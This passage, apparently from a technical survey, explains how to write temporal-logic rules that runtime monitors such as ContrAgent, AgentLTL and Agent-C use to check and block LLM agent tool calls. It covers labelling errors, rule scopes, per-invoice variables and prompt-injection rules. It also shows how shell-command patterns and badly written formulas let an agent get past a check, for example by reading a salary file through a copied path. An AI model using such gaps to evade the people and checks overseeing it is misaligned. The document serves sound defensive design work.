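ContrAgent's catalogue has no predicate that queries a database. The closest is `Match`, which compares an argument with a stored value. `Match` would work if the agent had already read the order and the harness had stored the order's payment method, though a session with several orders would need a way to track which method belongs to which order. Xiao and colleagues left out the policy rules that need facts from the database when they wrote their 37 rules for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

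The answer to a state query can go out of date before the tool call runs. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it doesn't account for a colleague editing the order between the query and the refund. An auditor who checks the run later can't rely on repeating the query either, because the database may have changed again, so Agent-C stores the answer in the event.

### Tools that can run any command

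`Call(pay)` is informative because `pay` does one thing. Many agents also have a tool that runs shell commands, and for them `Call(run_shell)` may be true at almost every event, whatever the agent is doing. The rule then has to look at the command itself. Suppose the harness sets read_secret to true when a command contains the text `/hr/salaries.csv`. All of these commands read the salary file:

- `cat /hr/salaries.csv`
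- `cd /hr && cat salaries.csv`
- `cat /hr/sal*`
- `cp -r /hr /tmp/x && cat /tmp/x/salaries.csv`

The pattern matches only the first. Searching for `/hr` would catch all four, but the agent could run the copy and the read as two separate commands. The second command would then no longer contain `/hr`. A short script could also assemble the path from pieces. The broader pattern would also match harmless commands, such as one that prints a note about the `/hr` folder.

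A shell offers endless ways to write the same action, so longer lists of patterns won't fix this. It is more reliable to give the agent a narrow `read_file` tool instead of the shell, or to have the operating system report which files a command opens and use those reports as events.

Text matching on data has a similar limit. Some of ContrAgent's rules guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. These rules treat a recipient as untrusted if its address appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's request. The matching still works if the agent adds text around the address, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not track information the model has rewritten.

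### Atoms that ignore their position

AgentLTL's standard atomic propositions, or atoms, describe the whole trace rather than a single event, which can change the meaning of a rule. Elkoussy and Perez give the example G(search → F cite), which they say requires a citation after every search. A user of their language might write this as G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)). But in their appendix, they define Called(t) as true if the tool t occurs anywhere in the trace, and state that all their atomic predicates apply to the trace as a whole. The published evaluation procedure is consistent with this, since it passes the current position to the temporal operators but not to ordinary atoms.

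Consider a run in which the agent cites first and searches second, so that no citation follows the search:

| Meaning of Called(t) | Called(search) at events 1 and 2 | F Called(cite) at events 1 and 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| t occurs anywhere in the trace | true, true | true, true | satisfied |
| the call at this event is t | false, true | true, false | violated |

Under the appendix's definition, Called(cite) has the same value at every event, so F Called(cite), G Called(cite) and plain Called(cite) are equivalent. The rule then requires only that an agent that searches also cites at some point, before or after the search. The definition also weakens Rule A, which, written as (¬Called(pay)) W Called(ask_user), accepts a run in which the agent pays first and asks the user afterwards.

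A worked example in the same appendix describes a scan through the trace's suffixes, which suggests another reading, in which Called(t) could be true if t occurs at the current event or later. This reading correctly rejects "cite, search", but it still accepts a payment followed by a question, because Called(ask_user) is already true at the payment.

This problem doesn't affect the scores that Elkoussy and Perez report for their main benchmark, because the constraints there use atoms such as InOrder and Before, which compare positions directly and need no temporal operators. AgentLTL also lets users define their own predicates, and these do receive the current position. A predicate that tests whether the call at that position is `search` gives the rule its intended meaning. ContrAgent evaluates all its predicates at the current event, so its `Call(search)` works this way. Anyone unsure about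 a checker can run it on the trace "cite, search" and see whether it reports a violation.

### Propositions that a model decides

No fixed test can reliably decide whether a text contains personal data or whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. A harness has to leave such questions to a classifier or a language model. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use the term "labelling function" for the component that assigns propositions. They prove that when their monitor reports a rule as violated or satisfied, no later events can change the verdict. The proof assumes that the labelling function makes no mistakes.

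The effect of a wrong label depends on where the label appears in the rule. Suppose Rule B applies after the agent reads any text that contains personal data. If the labeller misses such a text, the harness allows emails that it should refuse. If the labeller raises a false alarm, the harness refuses every external email for the rest of the run. If each of 50 harmless events has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. In Rule A, a single false positive permits all later payments.

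Alamdari and colleagues offer a version of their monitor that returns to the original formula after each final verdict, partly because labels can be wrong. This reset also erases the monitor's record of earlier events. If the agent reads the salaries and then sends two external emails, the first email breaks Rule B and resets the monitor. The second email passes because the monitor no longer has a record of the agent reading a secret.

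To find out whether language models work better as labellers or as judges, Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from agents in three simulated environments: a truck-delivery problem, a cooking game and a set of school science tasks. The agents had instructions to follow certain rules about order but sometimes broke them. The researchers then compared four ways of finding the violations:

- A model judged the log against the rules in English.
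- A model did the same with examples of compliance and violation.
- A model received those examples and also a correct list of the propositions true at each step.
- A model only labelled the propositions at each step, and the resetting monitor worked out the verdicts.

They scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the method reports. The monitor with a model as labeller did best, and even with small models it outperformed the largest models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they made mistakes about the order of events as well as in recognising them.

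A second experiment tested order alone. The researchers generated random steps, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether one event was followed, at any later point, by another. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models stayed accurate on this question when the events were up to 1,000 steps apart, but they too became less accurate when the formula was more complex.

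The first comparison somewhat favours the monitor. The researchers determined the true violations by running the same monitor with perfect labels, so the labelling method could err only in its labels, while a judge could also lose points by reading the English rule differently. A program could also extract every proposition exactly from the simulator's state. The results are a good reason to let a monitor check the order of events, but they don't show how accurately a model would label personal data in an email.

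Elkoussy and Perez show how far two labellers can differ on a vaguer proposition, that an agent's tool results supported its answer. They used 1,917 valid runs in which agents answered questions about code repositories. A pattern test, which required every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool output, accepted 20.9% of the answers. A language model that read the whole trace accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the runs, mostly because both rejected the answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

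Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the model treated passing the pattern test as necessary but not sufficient for accepting an answer, but their figures don't fit this. If the model and the pattern test disagreed on 22.4% of the runs, both accepted only about 2.5% of the answers, since (20.9 + 6.4 − 22.4) / 2 = 2.45. The pattern test therefore rejected more than half of the answers that the model accepted. A rule that used this proposition could give different verdicts on over a fifth of the runs, depending on the labeller.

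### When perfect labels barely help

Better labels may change very little for facts that the harness can read directly from the record. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. ContrAgent's rules detected 75.1% of these runs. When they replaced the most influential proposition, whether the task's main action had succeeded, with a perfect version, detection rose to 75.4%, or about 16 more runs.

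They attribute the remaining quarter to violations that their rules didn't cover. More accurate labels can't catch these, but additional rules might. The test used perfect labels for only one proposition, so it doesn't rule out errors in the others. Still, the decisive propositions in SOPBench are all structural, meaning they concern whether the agent called a tool and whether the call returned success.

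Xiao and colleagues don't extend this result to propositions about meaning, where they expect perfect labels to matter. ContrAgent missed 13% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people marked as safe or unsafe. The danger in the missed records lay in what the text meant, which ContrAgent's fixed tests could not detect.

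## Which kinds of rule recur, and how are they written correctly?

After choosing the propositions, the rule writer has to turn a sentence such as "confirm before paying" into a formula, and can easily write one that means something else. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. The temporal formula for this rule nests "until" five deep. The paper provides a catalogue of common rules with ready-made formulas, so that the rule writer only has to pick a pattern and fill in the propositions.

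### The catalogue and the survey behind it

The table gives each pattern's formula for a whole run, along with the number of real specifications that matched the pattern in their survey.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | G ¬P | 85 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | G P | 119 |
| Existence | P happens at least once | F P | 26 |
| Bounded existence | P happens at most twice (or another limit) | ¬F(P ∧ X F(P ∧ X F P)) | 1 |
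| Precedence | no P before the first S | (¬P) W S | 26 |
| Response | S follows every P | G(P → F S) | 245 |
| Precedence chain | S and then T come before any P | F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P ∧ X(¬P U T))) | 1 |
| Response chain | S and then T follow every P | G(P → F(S ∧ X F T)) | 8 |

Most of these formulas come from the Specification Patterns project's web page, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*. The exception is bounded existence, where the table's formula counts every event. The page's formula limits how often P *becomes* true, which suits a condition that lasts for a while, such as a lift standing at a floor, but it would count three transfers in a row as one and allow them under a limit of two.

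Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including hardware protocols, avionics and databases. They matched 511 (92%) to a pattern. The response, universality and absence patterns made up about 80% of the sample.

The match rate somewhat overstates how well the patterns fit. Dwyer and colleagues did the matching by hand, and they, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications. About 10 specifications were clearly wrong, but the researchers counted them as matches if the intention was obvious and fitted a pattern. The survey also doesn't show that patterns prevent mistakes. The researchers believed that patterns do, but acknowledged having only anecdotal evidence.

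Agents may need a different mix of rules from the one in the sample. Only 5% of the sample were precedence rules, but precedence rules such as "authenticate first" and "confirm first" are central to agent policies.

### Where a rule applies

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. For the absence of external sends, the five scopes give these formulas, where Q and R mark the start and end of the scope:

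| Scope | Formula |
|---|---|
| Globally | G ¬send |
| Before R | F R → (¬send U R) |
| After Q | G(Q → G ¬send) |
| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬send U R)) |
| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬send W R)) |

A scope includes its starting event but not its ending event. If the events that mark out a scope never occur, the rule is true. "No payment before a yes" should therefore be written as precedence, which gives Rule A. Written as absence with the scope "before yes", it becomes F yes → (¬pay U yes), which accepts a run in which the agent pays and never asks anyone. If the agent pays first, this formula is violated only if the user later says yes.

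A "between" rule causes similar trouble when a harness enforces it. Suppose an agent must not send external email between the start and end of an audit. If the agent starts the audit and then sends an email, the run can still comply as long as the audit never ends. The harness would therefore allow the email and later block the call that ends the audit. If the rule is written as "after start until end", the harness blocks the email.

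Of the 511 matching specifications in the survey, 438 had global scope. The next most common scope was "between", with 29, while "after-until" had 11. The catalogue may have encouraged people to use limited scopes. Among the specifications written by the researchers and people connected with them, the share with a limited scope rose from 5% before they developed the catalogue to 33% afterwards.

### Stricter templates from DECLARE

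Precedence and response don't pair events up one to one. The workflow system DECLARE has "alternate" templates that are stricter:

- Alternate precedence requires a new A before each B: (¬B W A) ∧ G(B → Xw(¬B W A)).
- Alternate response requires a B after each A and before the next A: G(A → X(¬A U B)).

DECLARE also has "chain" templates, but there the word means that one event comes directly after another. In the catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues, a chain is a sequence that may have other events in between.

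These patterns and templates cover many rules that an agent's owner might want:

| Rule in plain words | Pattern and scope | LTLf formula |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer before reading an order | precedence, globally | (¬read_order) W authenticated |
| Get a new yes for each payment | alternate precedence, globally | (¬pay W yes) ∧ G(pay → Xw(¬pay W yes)) |
| Make no edits after the audit check | absence, after the check | G(audit → G ¬edit) |
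| Make at most two transfers | bounded existence, globally | ¬F(transfer ∧ X F(transfer ∧ X F transfer)) |
| Close what was opened | response, globally | G(open → F close) |
| After a refused payment, escalate before making any payment | constrained response, globally | G(pay_refused → (¬pay U escalate)) |
| After reading untrusted text, send nothing until the user confirms | absence, after the read until a confirmation | G(read → (¬send W confirm)) |
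| Send a receipt for each payment before making the next | alternate response, globally | G(pay → X(¬pay U receipt)) |
| After a failed deployment, roll back and then notify the team | response chain, globally | G(failed → F(rollback ∧ X F notify)) |

The rule about refused payments follows the response pattern but also forbids something between the trigger and the response. Dwyer and colleagues found 41 specifications of this kind and added the variant to their catalogue. The rule works only if the agent's harness records refusals.

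The formula for "close what was opened" holds even if an agent opens two files and then closes only one, because it doesn't specify which file the agent must close. Fixing this requires a rule that compares the arguments of different calls.

### One approval, many payments

Suppose the user approves one payment and the agent pays twice:

yes, pay, pay

This run satisfies Rule A and its past-time form because a yes precedes both payments. If the owner wanted a separate yes for each payment, Rule A is the wrong formula.

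Alternate precedence rejects the run. After the first payment, it requires ¬pay W yes to hold from the next event, but the next event is another payment with no new yes. The past-time version may be easier to read:

G(pay → Y(¬pay S yes))

Each payment the agent makes must come after an approval, with no other payment in between. A monitor only needs to store whether an unused approval exists. An approval sets this to true, and a payment sets it to false.

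Like the ban on two payments in a row, the future-time formula needs the weak next, Xw, so that a run may end with a payment. Rule writers should check the notation before copying such a formula into another tool, because the subscript w does not always mean the weak next. Elkoussy and Perez define AgentLTL's X as the strong next and say it is sometimes written with a subscript w, whereas Fionda and colleagues use that subscript for the weak next.

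Alternate precedence rejects "yes, yes, pay, pay", even if the user approved two different invoices in advance, because the second yes does not add another approval. No LTLf formula can express "never more payments than approvals" for runs of any length, since its automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of unused approvals. A harness can keep that number in a counter instead.

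AgentLTL's InstanceBefore predicate also works for a fixed number of payments. It compares the order of particular calls to two tools, so one constraint can require the first approval to precede the first payment, another can require the second approval to precede the second payment, and so on. Each constraint should apply only if its payment occurs. None of these versions checks what the user agreed to, though a confirmation's validity depends partly on that.

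### A "before" that requires both calls

AgentLTL has a predicate called Before, which looks convenient for writing Rule A. In their appendix, Elkoussy and Perez define Before(t1, t2) as true if the first call to t1 comes earlier than the first call to t2. It is false if the agent never calls t1 or never calls t2.

In the runs below, the user answers yes to every question.

| Run | Before(ask_user, pay) | Rule A | A new yes for each payment |
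|---|---|---|---|
| read a file | false | true | true |
| ask | false | true | true |
| ask, pay | true | true | true |
| ask, pay, pay | true | true | false |
| pay, ask | false | false | false |

In the first two runs, Before marks the agent as a violator even though it pays nobody and so can't have paid without permission. The fourth run shows that Before also doesn't require a new approval for each payment, because it ignores every call after the first. It checks only tool names, so the result would be the same if the user had answered no.

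To get Rule A's verdict on all five runs, the author can add the missing condition:

¬Called(pay) ∨ Before(ask_user, pay)

This accepts any run without a payment and checks the order in the others. Here it helps that Called refers to the whole trace.

Elkoussy and Perez's definition makes sense in their benchmark because they generate the constraints from a correct run of each task. Both calls are therefore supposed to occur, and an agent that skips one has made a mistake. The predicate causes problems when someone reuses it for a rule that only gives permission.

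During a run, Before(ask_user, pay) stays false until the agent pays. AgentLTL still allows the agent to ask the user, because a later payment can make the predicate true.

WithinSteps, the AgentLTL predicate for deadlines, has a similar restriction. It counts the steps from the first call of one tool to the next call of another. If a receipt must follow each payment within five steps, WithinSteps would check only the first payment.

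### A formula that leaves out its trigger

An appendix to ContrAgent's paper lists four rules that a filter without memory cannot enforce. Xiao and colleagues describe one of them as requiring reconfirmation before a send once the agent has read untrusted content. This is a defence against prompt injection. With full names in place of the abbreviations, the printed formula is:

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

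This is simply (¬send) W confirm. It doesn't mention the read at all, and it has the same form as the first rule in their list, which allows a refund only after a policy check. It therefore accepts this run:

confirm, read, send

The user confirmed before the agent read the untrusted text, so the confirmation can't have taken the text into account. The formula is also too strict in another case, because it forbids an agent that has read nothing untrusted from sending anything without a confirmation. The description calls for this formula instead:

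G(read → (¬send W confirm))

Using a template might still produce the wrong formula. "After a read, a confirmation must precede any send" sounds like precedence with the scope "after read", for which Specification Patterns gives G ¬read ∨ F(read ∧ (¬send W confirm)). If any reads occur, this formula requires only that at least one of them has no unconfirmed send after it, so a later read can satisfy the formula despite an earlier violation.

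| Run | Printed formula | Template for precedence after a read | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, send | false | false | false |
| read, confirm, send | true | true | true |
| confirm, read, send | true | false | false |
| send | false | true | true |
| read, send, read | false | true | false |

In the last run, the agent breaks the rule and then reads another untrusted text. Nothing follows the second read, so the template accepts the run.

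The catalogue lists the corrected formula under absence, with the scope "after read until confirm". This states the same rule as a prohibition, that no send may occur between a read and the next confirmation.

The mistake in ContrAgent's appendix may be only in the printed table. For the prompt-injection experiment, Xiao and colleagues describe a check that traces where a recipient's address came from, and the printed formula does not express that check.

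### How to test a formula

A formula can be tested on a few short traces whose correct verdicts are known, but one trace that breaks the rule and one that complies aren't enough. Xiao and colleagues made one of each for each of their four rules, and ContrAgent classified all eight correctly. The first two runs in the table above are a natural pair for the reconfirmation rule, but all three formulas give the right verdicts on both, so this pair can't distinguish them.

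Distinguishing the formulas requires less obvious traces, such as a run in which the trigger never occurs, one in which it occurs twice, one with the right events in the wrong order, and one that ends immediately after the restricted action. Testing the formulas on these traces would have revealed every mistake described above.

The accepting traces should cover every way of complying. The shop policy quoted in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* lets an agent identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode. The paper's specification accepts only the email lookup, so it would stop an agent that complied by using the name and postcode from reading the order. A single accepting trace with a name and postcode lookup would reveal this error.

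If an author is torn between two formulas, φ and ψ, a solver can look for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, and then for one that satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. Any trace it finds gives the author a concrete question to answer: should this run be allowed? For the printed and corrected versions of the reconfirmation rule, "confirm, read, send" is one such trace and "send" is another. If neither search succeeds, the formulas agree on every trace the solver considered. (Solvers often limit the length of the traces, which makes the search easier.)

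A rule can hold simply because its trigger never occurred, so the rule's author should also check that the trigger fires, by evaluating `F trigger` on the same runs. A similar problem affected the pattern test that Elkoussy and Perez used to check whether tool results supported an agent's answer. When they told the models to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the test rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the larger models' gains came from refusals, which passed because they contained nothing to check.

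A more systematic method is to identify the reasons a trace satisfies a formula. Fionda and colleagues define a sufficient reason as a smallest set of facts about the trace that guarantees the verdict, whatever else changes. For the printed reconfirmation formula on "confirm, read, send", the only sufficient reason is the confirmation at the first event. It includes neither the read nor the send, so the rule's author can see that the formula doesn't require the confirmation to come after the read.

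Their method also finds the smallest changes that would reverse a verdict. But listing every explanation can take a long time. On six sets of real event logs, their program finished within its time limit in 1,053 of 3,422 cases. Short test traces should be much easier because they contain far fewer facts.

Finally, someone can translate the formula back into plain language and compare it with the original requirement. When a language model writes the rules in ContrAgent, the model drafts the formula, a program fills in the predicates, and a person reviews an English translation. The translation has to come from the formula alone, because a translator who has seen the requirement may repeat what the formula was supposed to mean. A faithful translation of the printed reconfirmation rule is "send nothing before the first confirmation", which makes it easy to notice that the read is missing.

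## How can a rule tie one call to the same order, file or person in another call?

Suppose the user approves invoice 17 and the agent then pays invoice 18. Rule A, (¬pay) W yes, holds on this run because a yes came before the payment. Its propositions show that the user approved something and that the agent paid something, but they leave out the invoice numbers. A version with a variable catches the mistake:

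∀x G(pay(x) → O yes(x))

Here, ∀x means "for every value of x", pay(x) is true when the agent pays invoice x, and yes(x) is true when the user agrees to that payment. With x = 18, the formula is false at the payment because yes(18) was never true. A monitor only has to check the invoices that appear in payments, even though x can take infinitely many values, because the rule holds trivially for any invoice the agent never pays.

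Rules that link events through shared data are called parametric properties, and they can have several variables. If the user approves 400 euros for invoice 17 and the agent pays 4,000, the rule above still holds. Preventing this takes a second variable for the amount:

∀x ∀a G(pay(x, a) → O yes(x, a))

| Run | Rule A | Same invoice | Same invoice and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes(17, 400), pay(17, 400) | true | true | true |
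| yes(17, 400), pay(18, 400) | true | false | false |
| yes(17, 400), pay(17, 4000) | true | true | false |
| yes(17, 400), yes(18, 90), pay(17, 90) | true | true | false |

In the last run, the user approved something for invoice 17 and separately approved a payment of 90 euros, but did not approve 90 euros for invoice 17. A harness that checked the invoice and the amount separately would accept a payment of 90 euros for invoice 17. The formula rejects it because both values have to come from the same approval.

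Variables also fix some rules that are wrong when written with propositions alone. "Close what was opened" becomes ∀x G(open(x) → F close(x)), which requires the agent to close every file it opens. Alternate precedence becomes ∀x G(pay(x) → Y(¬pay(x) S yes(x))), which accepts the sequence yes(17), yes(18), pay(17), pay(18) but still rejects a second payment of invoice 17 without a new yes.

### One monitor for each value

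One way to check such a rule is to split the run by data value. Rosu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, treat a run as many shorter traces merged together, which they call slices. For Rule A, the rule's author keeps the formula without variables and declares that both `yes` and `pay` carry an invoice number. The monitor then does the following at each event:

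1. It reads the invoice number.
2. It finds the copy of Rule A's automaton for that number, or starts a new copy.
3. It advances that copy and leaves the others unchanged.

The run yes(17), pay(18), pay(17) has two slices. The slice for invoice 17 is "yes, pay", which satisfies Rule A. The slice for invoice 18 is just "pay", which violates it, so the monitor can report which invoice caused the violation.

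Some events have no invoice number. If the user revokes all approvals at once, that event belongs in every slice, including those of invoices the agent has not mentioned yet. The monitor therefore has to keep one copy of the automaton for events without a number. When a new number appears, the monitor duplicates that copy in its current state, because a copy that began in the start state would miss the earlier events.

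Slicing also changes the meaning of X, because the next event in a slice may come much later in the run. In the run pay(17), pay(18), receipt(17), receipt(18), each slice is "pay, receipt" and satisfies G(pay → X receipt). The formula ∀x G(pay(x) → X receipt(x)) is false on the whole run because the event after pay(17) is pay(18).

Basic slicing applies the same rule to every slice, so it can't nest "there is" inside "for each", as in "for each invoice, there is one person who both checked and approved it". According to *Runtime verification of parametric properties using SMEDL*, a related technique called quantified event automata allows such nesting.

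Monitors that rewrite formulas can also carry data. *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, by Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, gives an example rule that whenever a variable x has a positive value k, a variable y must later equal k. The monitor records the value of k and puts it into the remaining formula. In the same way, pay(17) would add F receipt(17) and pay(18) would add F receipt(18). A receipt for invoice 18 would then satisfy the requirement for that payment only, not for both payments as under Rule C.

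### Tables of past values

A monitor for past-time rules normally stores one truth value for each temporal operator. If the rule has a variable, that truth value can differ between invoices. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) describes a monitor that stores, for each part of the formula, the set of values that make it true. For O yes(x), this is a table of all invoices approved so far.

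The rule that an edit invalidates an approval shows how the table changes. Without a variable, editing any invoice cancels every approval. The version with a variable cancels only the approval of the edited invoice:

∀x G(pay(x) → (¬edit(x) S yes(x)))

| Event | Invoices with a valid approval | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| yes(17) | 17 | none |
| yes(18) | 17, 18 | none |
| edit(18) | 17 | none |
| pay(17) | 17 | none |
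| pay(18) | 17 | invoice 18 |

An approval adds an invoice to the table, and an edit removes it. At each event, the monitor checks whether the agent is paying an invoice that isn't in the table. It has to start from the payment because infinitely many possible invoices have no approval. An IBM report by Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues describes automata that can represent such infinite sets, as well as a simpler version for finite tables that can run on an ordinary relational database. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a tool that uses an algorithm for finite tables.

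The logic is "metric" because its operators can have time limits. If an approval expires after 24 hours, the monitor stores the approval's time in the table and deletes the row once the 24 hours have passed. Rules about the future must have a time limit in this method. For example, a rule can require a receipt within 24 hours of the payment, and the monitor waits for the receipt or the deadline before it gives a verdict. The method can't check Rule C because that rule has no deadline.

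### A solver query over the whole trace

Agent-C's rule about customers and orders involves two calls with no value in common. The lookup takes an email address and `get_order_details` takes an order number, so only the shop's database connects them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the `before(...)` predicate that makes this connection translates into first-order logic roughly as follows:

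∀t (the call at t reads order o → ∃t′ < t (the call at t′ is a lookup whose result is the owner of o))

Suppose the agent has looked up customer 5 and now proposes to read an order that belongs to customer 8. Agent-C queries the database for the order's owner. It then translates the recorded lookup, the proposed call and the rule into logical formulas, and its solver, Z3, searches for a compliant trace that begins with these two events. The rule requires a lookup that returned 8 before this order is read, but the only earlier lookup returned 5. Later calls can't change this, so no compliant trace exists and Agent-C refuses the call.

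Slicing by order number would not work here because the lookup has no order number. A harness could still use slicing if it first found out which customer owns the order and attached that customer's ID to both events.

Any earlier lookup satisfies the rule, not just the latest, so an agent that looks up two customers in the same conversation may read both customers' orders. If a shop wants each new lookup to replace the last one, its rule must also require that the agent has not looked up a different customer since the matching lookup.

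The solver needs much more computation than a table. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* limits it to two minutes and reuses work from earlier queries. With the model Qwen3-32B, ordinary customer-service tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any safeguard. The difference includes both the solver's time and the time the model spent replacing refused calls.

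### Quantifiers over values found in the trace

In AgentLTL, a rule can contain "for every x in D" or "for some x in D", where D is a list of values that a function extracts from the recorded trace. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate such a rule by substituting each value in D for x and checking the resulting formulas one by one. If D is empty, "for every" is true and "for some" is false.

The choice of D can therefore decide the verdict. Suppose D contains the invoice numbers from the user's approvals. If the user approves invoice 17 and the agent pays invoice 18, D contains only 17. The agent never paid invoice 17, so the rule holds and the mistake goes unnoticed. If the agent pays without asking anyone, D is empty and the rule holds again. With D taken from the payments, the rule catches both mistakes. In general, D should take its values from the calls that the rule restricts, not from the calls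 that give permission.

In AgentLTL, a rule such as "approve this invoice before paying it" needs a custom predicate that checks both the order of the calls and their arguments. Among the standard predicates, `Before` checks only order and `CalledWith` only arguments.

During a run, D grows as new values appear, which affects when a verdict is final. A yes settles Rule A permanently. It never settles the rule with a variable, because after yes(17) the agent may pay invoice 17 but could still propose a payment for invoice 18.

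"For some" has the opposite problem. For example, a rule may require the agent to keep at least one of its backups. If the agent makes one backup and deletes it, the formula is permanently false for that backup, because no later event can restore it. But the agent can still make a second backup and keep it. A monitor that combined the verdicts for the backups seen so far would wrongly report a permanent violation.

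### Storing a few chosen values

ContrAgent has no quantifiers, but its `Match` predicate can compare an argument with a value stored under a name, called a context key. For invoices, the harness could store the number and amount each time the user says yes. The rule would then be:

G(Call(pay) → (Match(invoice, approved_invoice) ∧ Match(amount, approved_amount)))

If no approval exists yet, the keys are empty and the payment fails the test. Because `Match` is either true or false at each event, the formula still translates into a finite automaton. Xiao and colleagues can still test their library for conflicts. For numeric predicates, they add facts, such as the fact that "at most 5 calls" excludes "more than 7 calls".

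The limitation is that each key holds one value. If the user approves invoice 17 and then invoice 18, the second approval overwrites the first, and the harness refuses to pay invoice 17. Two sets of keys would handle two approvals, but no fixed number of keys is enough for runs of any length. The standard predicates therefore can't state any of these rules in general:

- The agent may pay any invoice that the user approved earlier.
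- The agent must close every file it opened.
- The agent must not pay the same invoice twice.

A developer could get around this by adding a predicate that searches the session's history for an approval of the invoice in the current call. Xiao and colleagues' definition allows such a predicate, since the session state includes the event history. But then custom code, rather than the formula, checks that the approval came before the current call, and a test for conflicts between formulas doesn't cover that code.

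### Totals and counts

Some rules depend on several values together. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a refund may not exceed 42 dollars, so the harness refuses a refund of 50. Two refunds of 30 dollars both pass, although the customer receives 60. If the owner meant to limit the total, the rule should be G(refund_total ≤ 42), where refund_total includes the refund that the agent is proposing:

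| Proposed refund | Limit on each call | Total with this refund | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | allowed | 30 | allowed |
| 30 | allowed | 60 | refused |
| 12 | allowed | 42 | allowed |

The harness has to restore the total to 30 after the refusal, or it would also refuse the 12-dollar refund. It should also reject negative amounts, which would lower the total and allow larger refunds. ContrAgent's catalogue has counters for calls and tokens but none that adds up an argument's values across calls, so a developer would have to supply one.

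If a refund limit applies to each customer separately, the harness needs one total per customer. The rule is ∀c G(refund_total(c) ≤ 42). The logic behind MonPoly has an extension for calculating such totals.

A sum over a table can be too low if the table is a set, because a set keeps only one copy of identical rows. If each row stores only the customer and the amount, two 30-dollar refunds to the same customer become one row, and the total is 30 dollars instead of 60. Each row therefore also needs something unique to the call, such as its position in the trace.

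Agent-C's predicates don't include a sum either, but a state query could return the total from the shop's own records. With a suitable function from the tool's developers, the condition on a refund would be:

`state(total_refunded(customer_id)) + amount <= 42`

This would also count refunds from before the current run, which a counter that starts at zero would miss.

### What variables cost

An automaton for a rule without variables has a fixed number of states, but a monitor for a rule with variables may have to store every value that appears in the run. Basin and colleagues prove that, under certain restrictions, their monitor's memory grows at most polynomially with the number of different values in the run. The growth is faster when a rule combines values. With 100 customers and 100 orders, a table of pairs can have 10,000 rows, and with three nested quantifiers over 100 values each,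 AgentLTL has to check a million formulas.

*Runtime verification* describes monitoring with variables as drastically harder than monitoring without them. It represents the data using binary decision diagrams, graphs that can store large sets compactly by sharing their common parts.

Deleting old values is another option, but the monitor has to know which ones it no longer needs. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) explains that slicing monitors for Java programs rely on garbage collection, which removes objects that the program can no longer reach. When an object is removed, the monitor can delete the data it kept for that object and report that a required event involving it will never happen.

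Agents provide no such signal, since a model can write "invoice 17" again at any time. A harness could instead delete data after a time limit, but this is safe only for some rules. If it deletes the record of an approval, it refuses a payment it should allow, and the agent can ask for approval again. But deleting the record of a payment can let the agent pay the same invoice twice.

Variables also make it harder to reason about possible future calls. A program can determine whether any trace satisfies a given LTLf formula, whichever formula it is, so it can find conflicts between rules and compare two versions of a rule. No program can do this for every formula of first-order temporal logic. Checking a past-time rule on the recorded events avoids the problem because it doesn't require searching through possible continuations.

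Agent-C does need such a search, so its solver may time out. Under its published procedure, Agent-C then refuses the call, which may block a legitimate call but doesn't let a violation through.

### When one person has two names

All of these methods depend on recognising when two values refer to the same thing. A simple text comparison treats "17", "017" and "INV-17" as three invoices, and "Acme" and "ACME Ltd" as two companies. The model writes the arguments itself, so it may refer to the same thing differently within a single run.

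When calls use different identifiers for the same invoice or customer, the effect depends on the kind of rule. If the user approves "INV-17" and the agent pays "17", a rule that requires approval before payment blocks a legitimate payment, which is inconvenient but will probably be noticed. A rule against paying twice fails silently, because the agent can pay "17" and then "INV-17" without triggering it. Similarly, a customer with two accounts can receive 42 dollars on each without triggering the rule.

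The reverse error is to treat different things as the same. If a rule identifies customers by name, verifying one John Smith lets the agent access the orders of every other John Smith.

Harnesses can reduce these errors by converting values to a standard form before comparing them, for example by removing leading zeros and writing all amounts in the same currency. Looking up each value in the system that assigned it and comparing the resulting IDs is safer still. Agent-C's rule already compares customer IDs, so the spelling of a name doesn't matter. However, if the database has two IDs for the same person, no formula over those IDs can detect the duplicate.

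## How should a rule about human confirmation be written?

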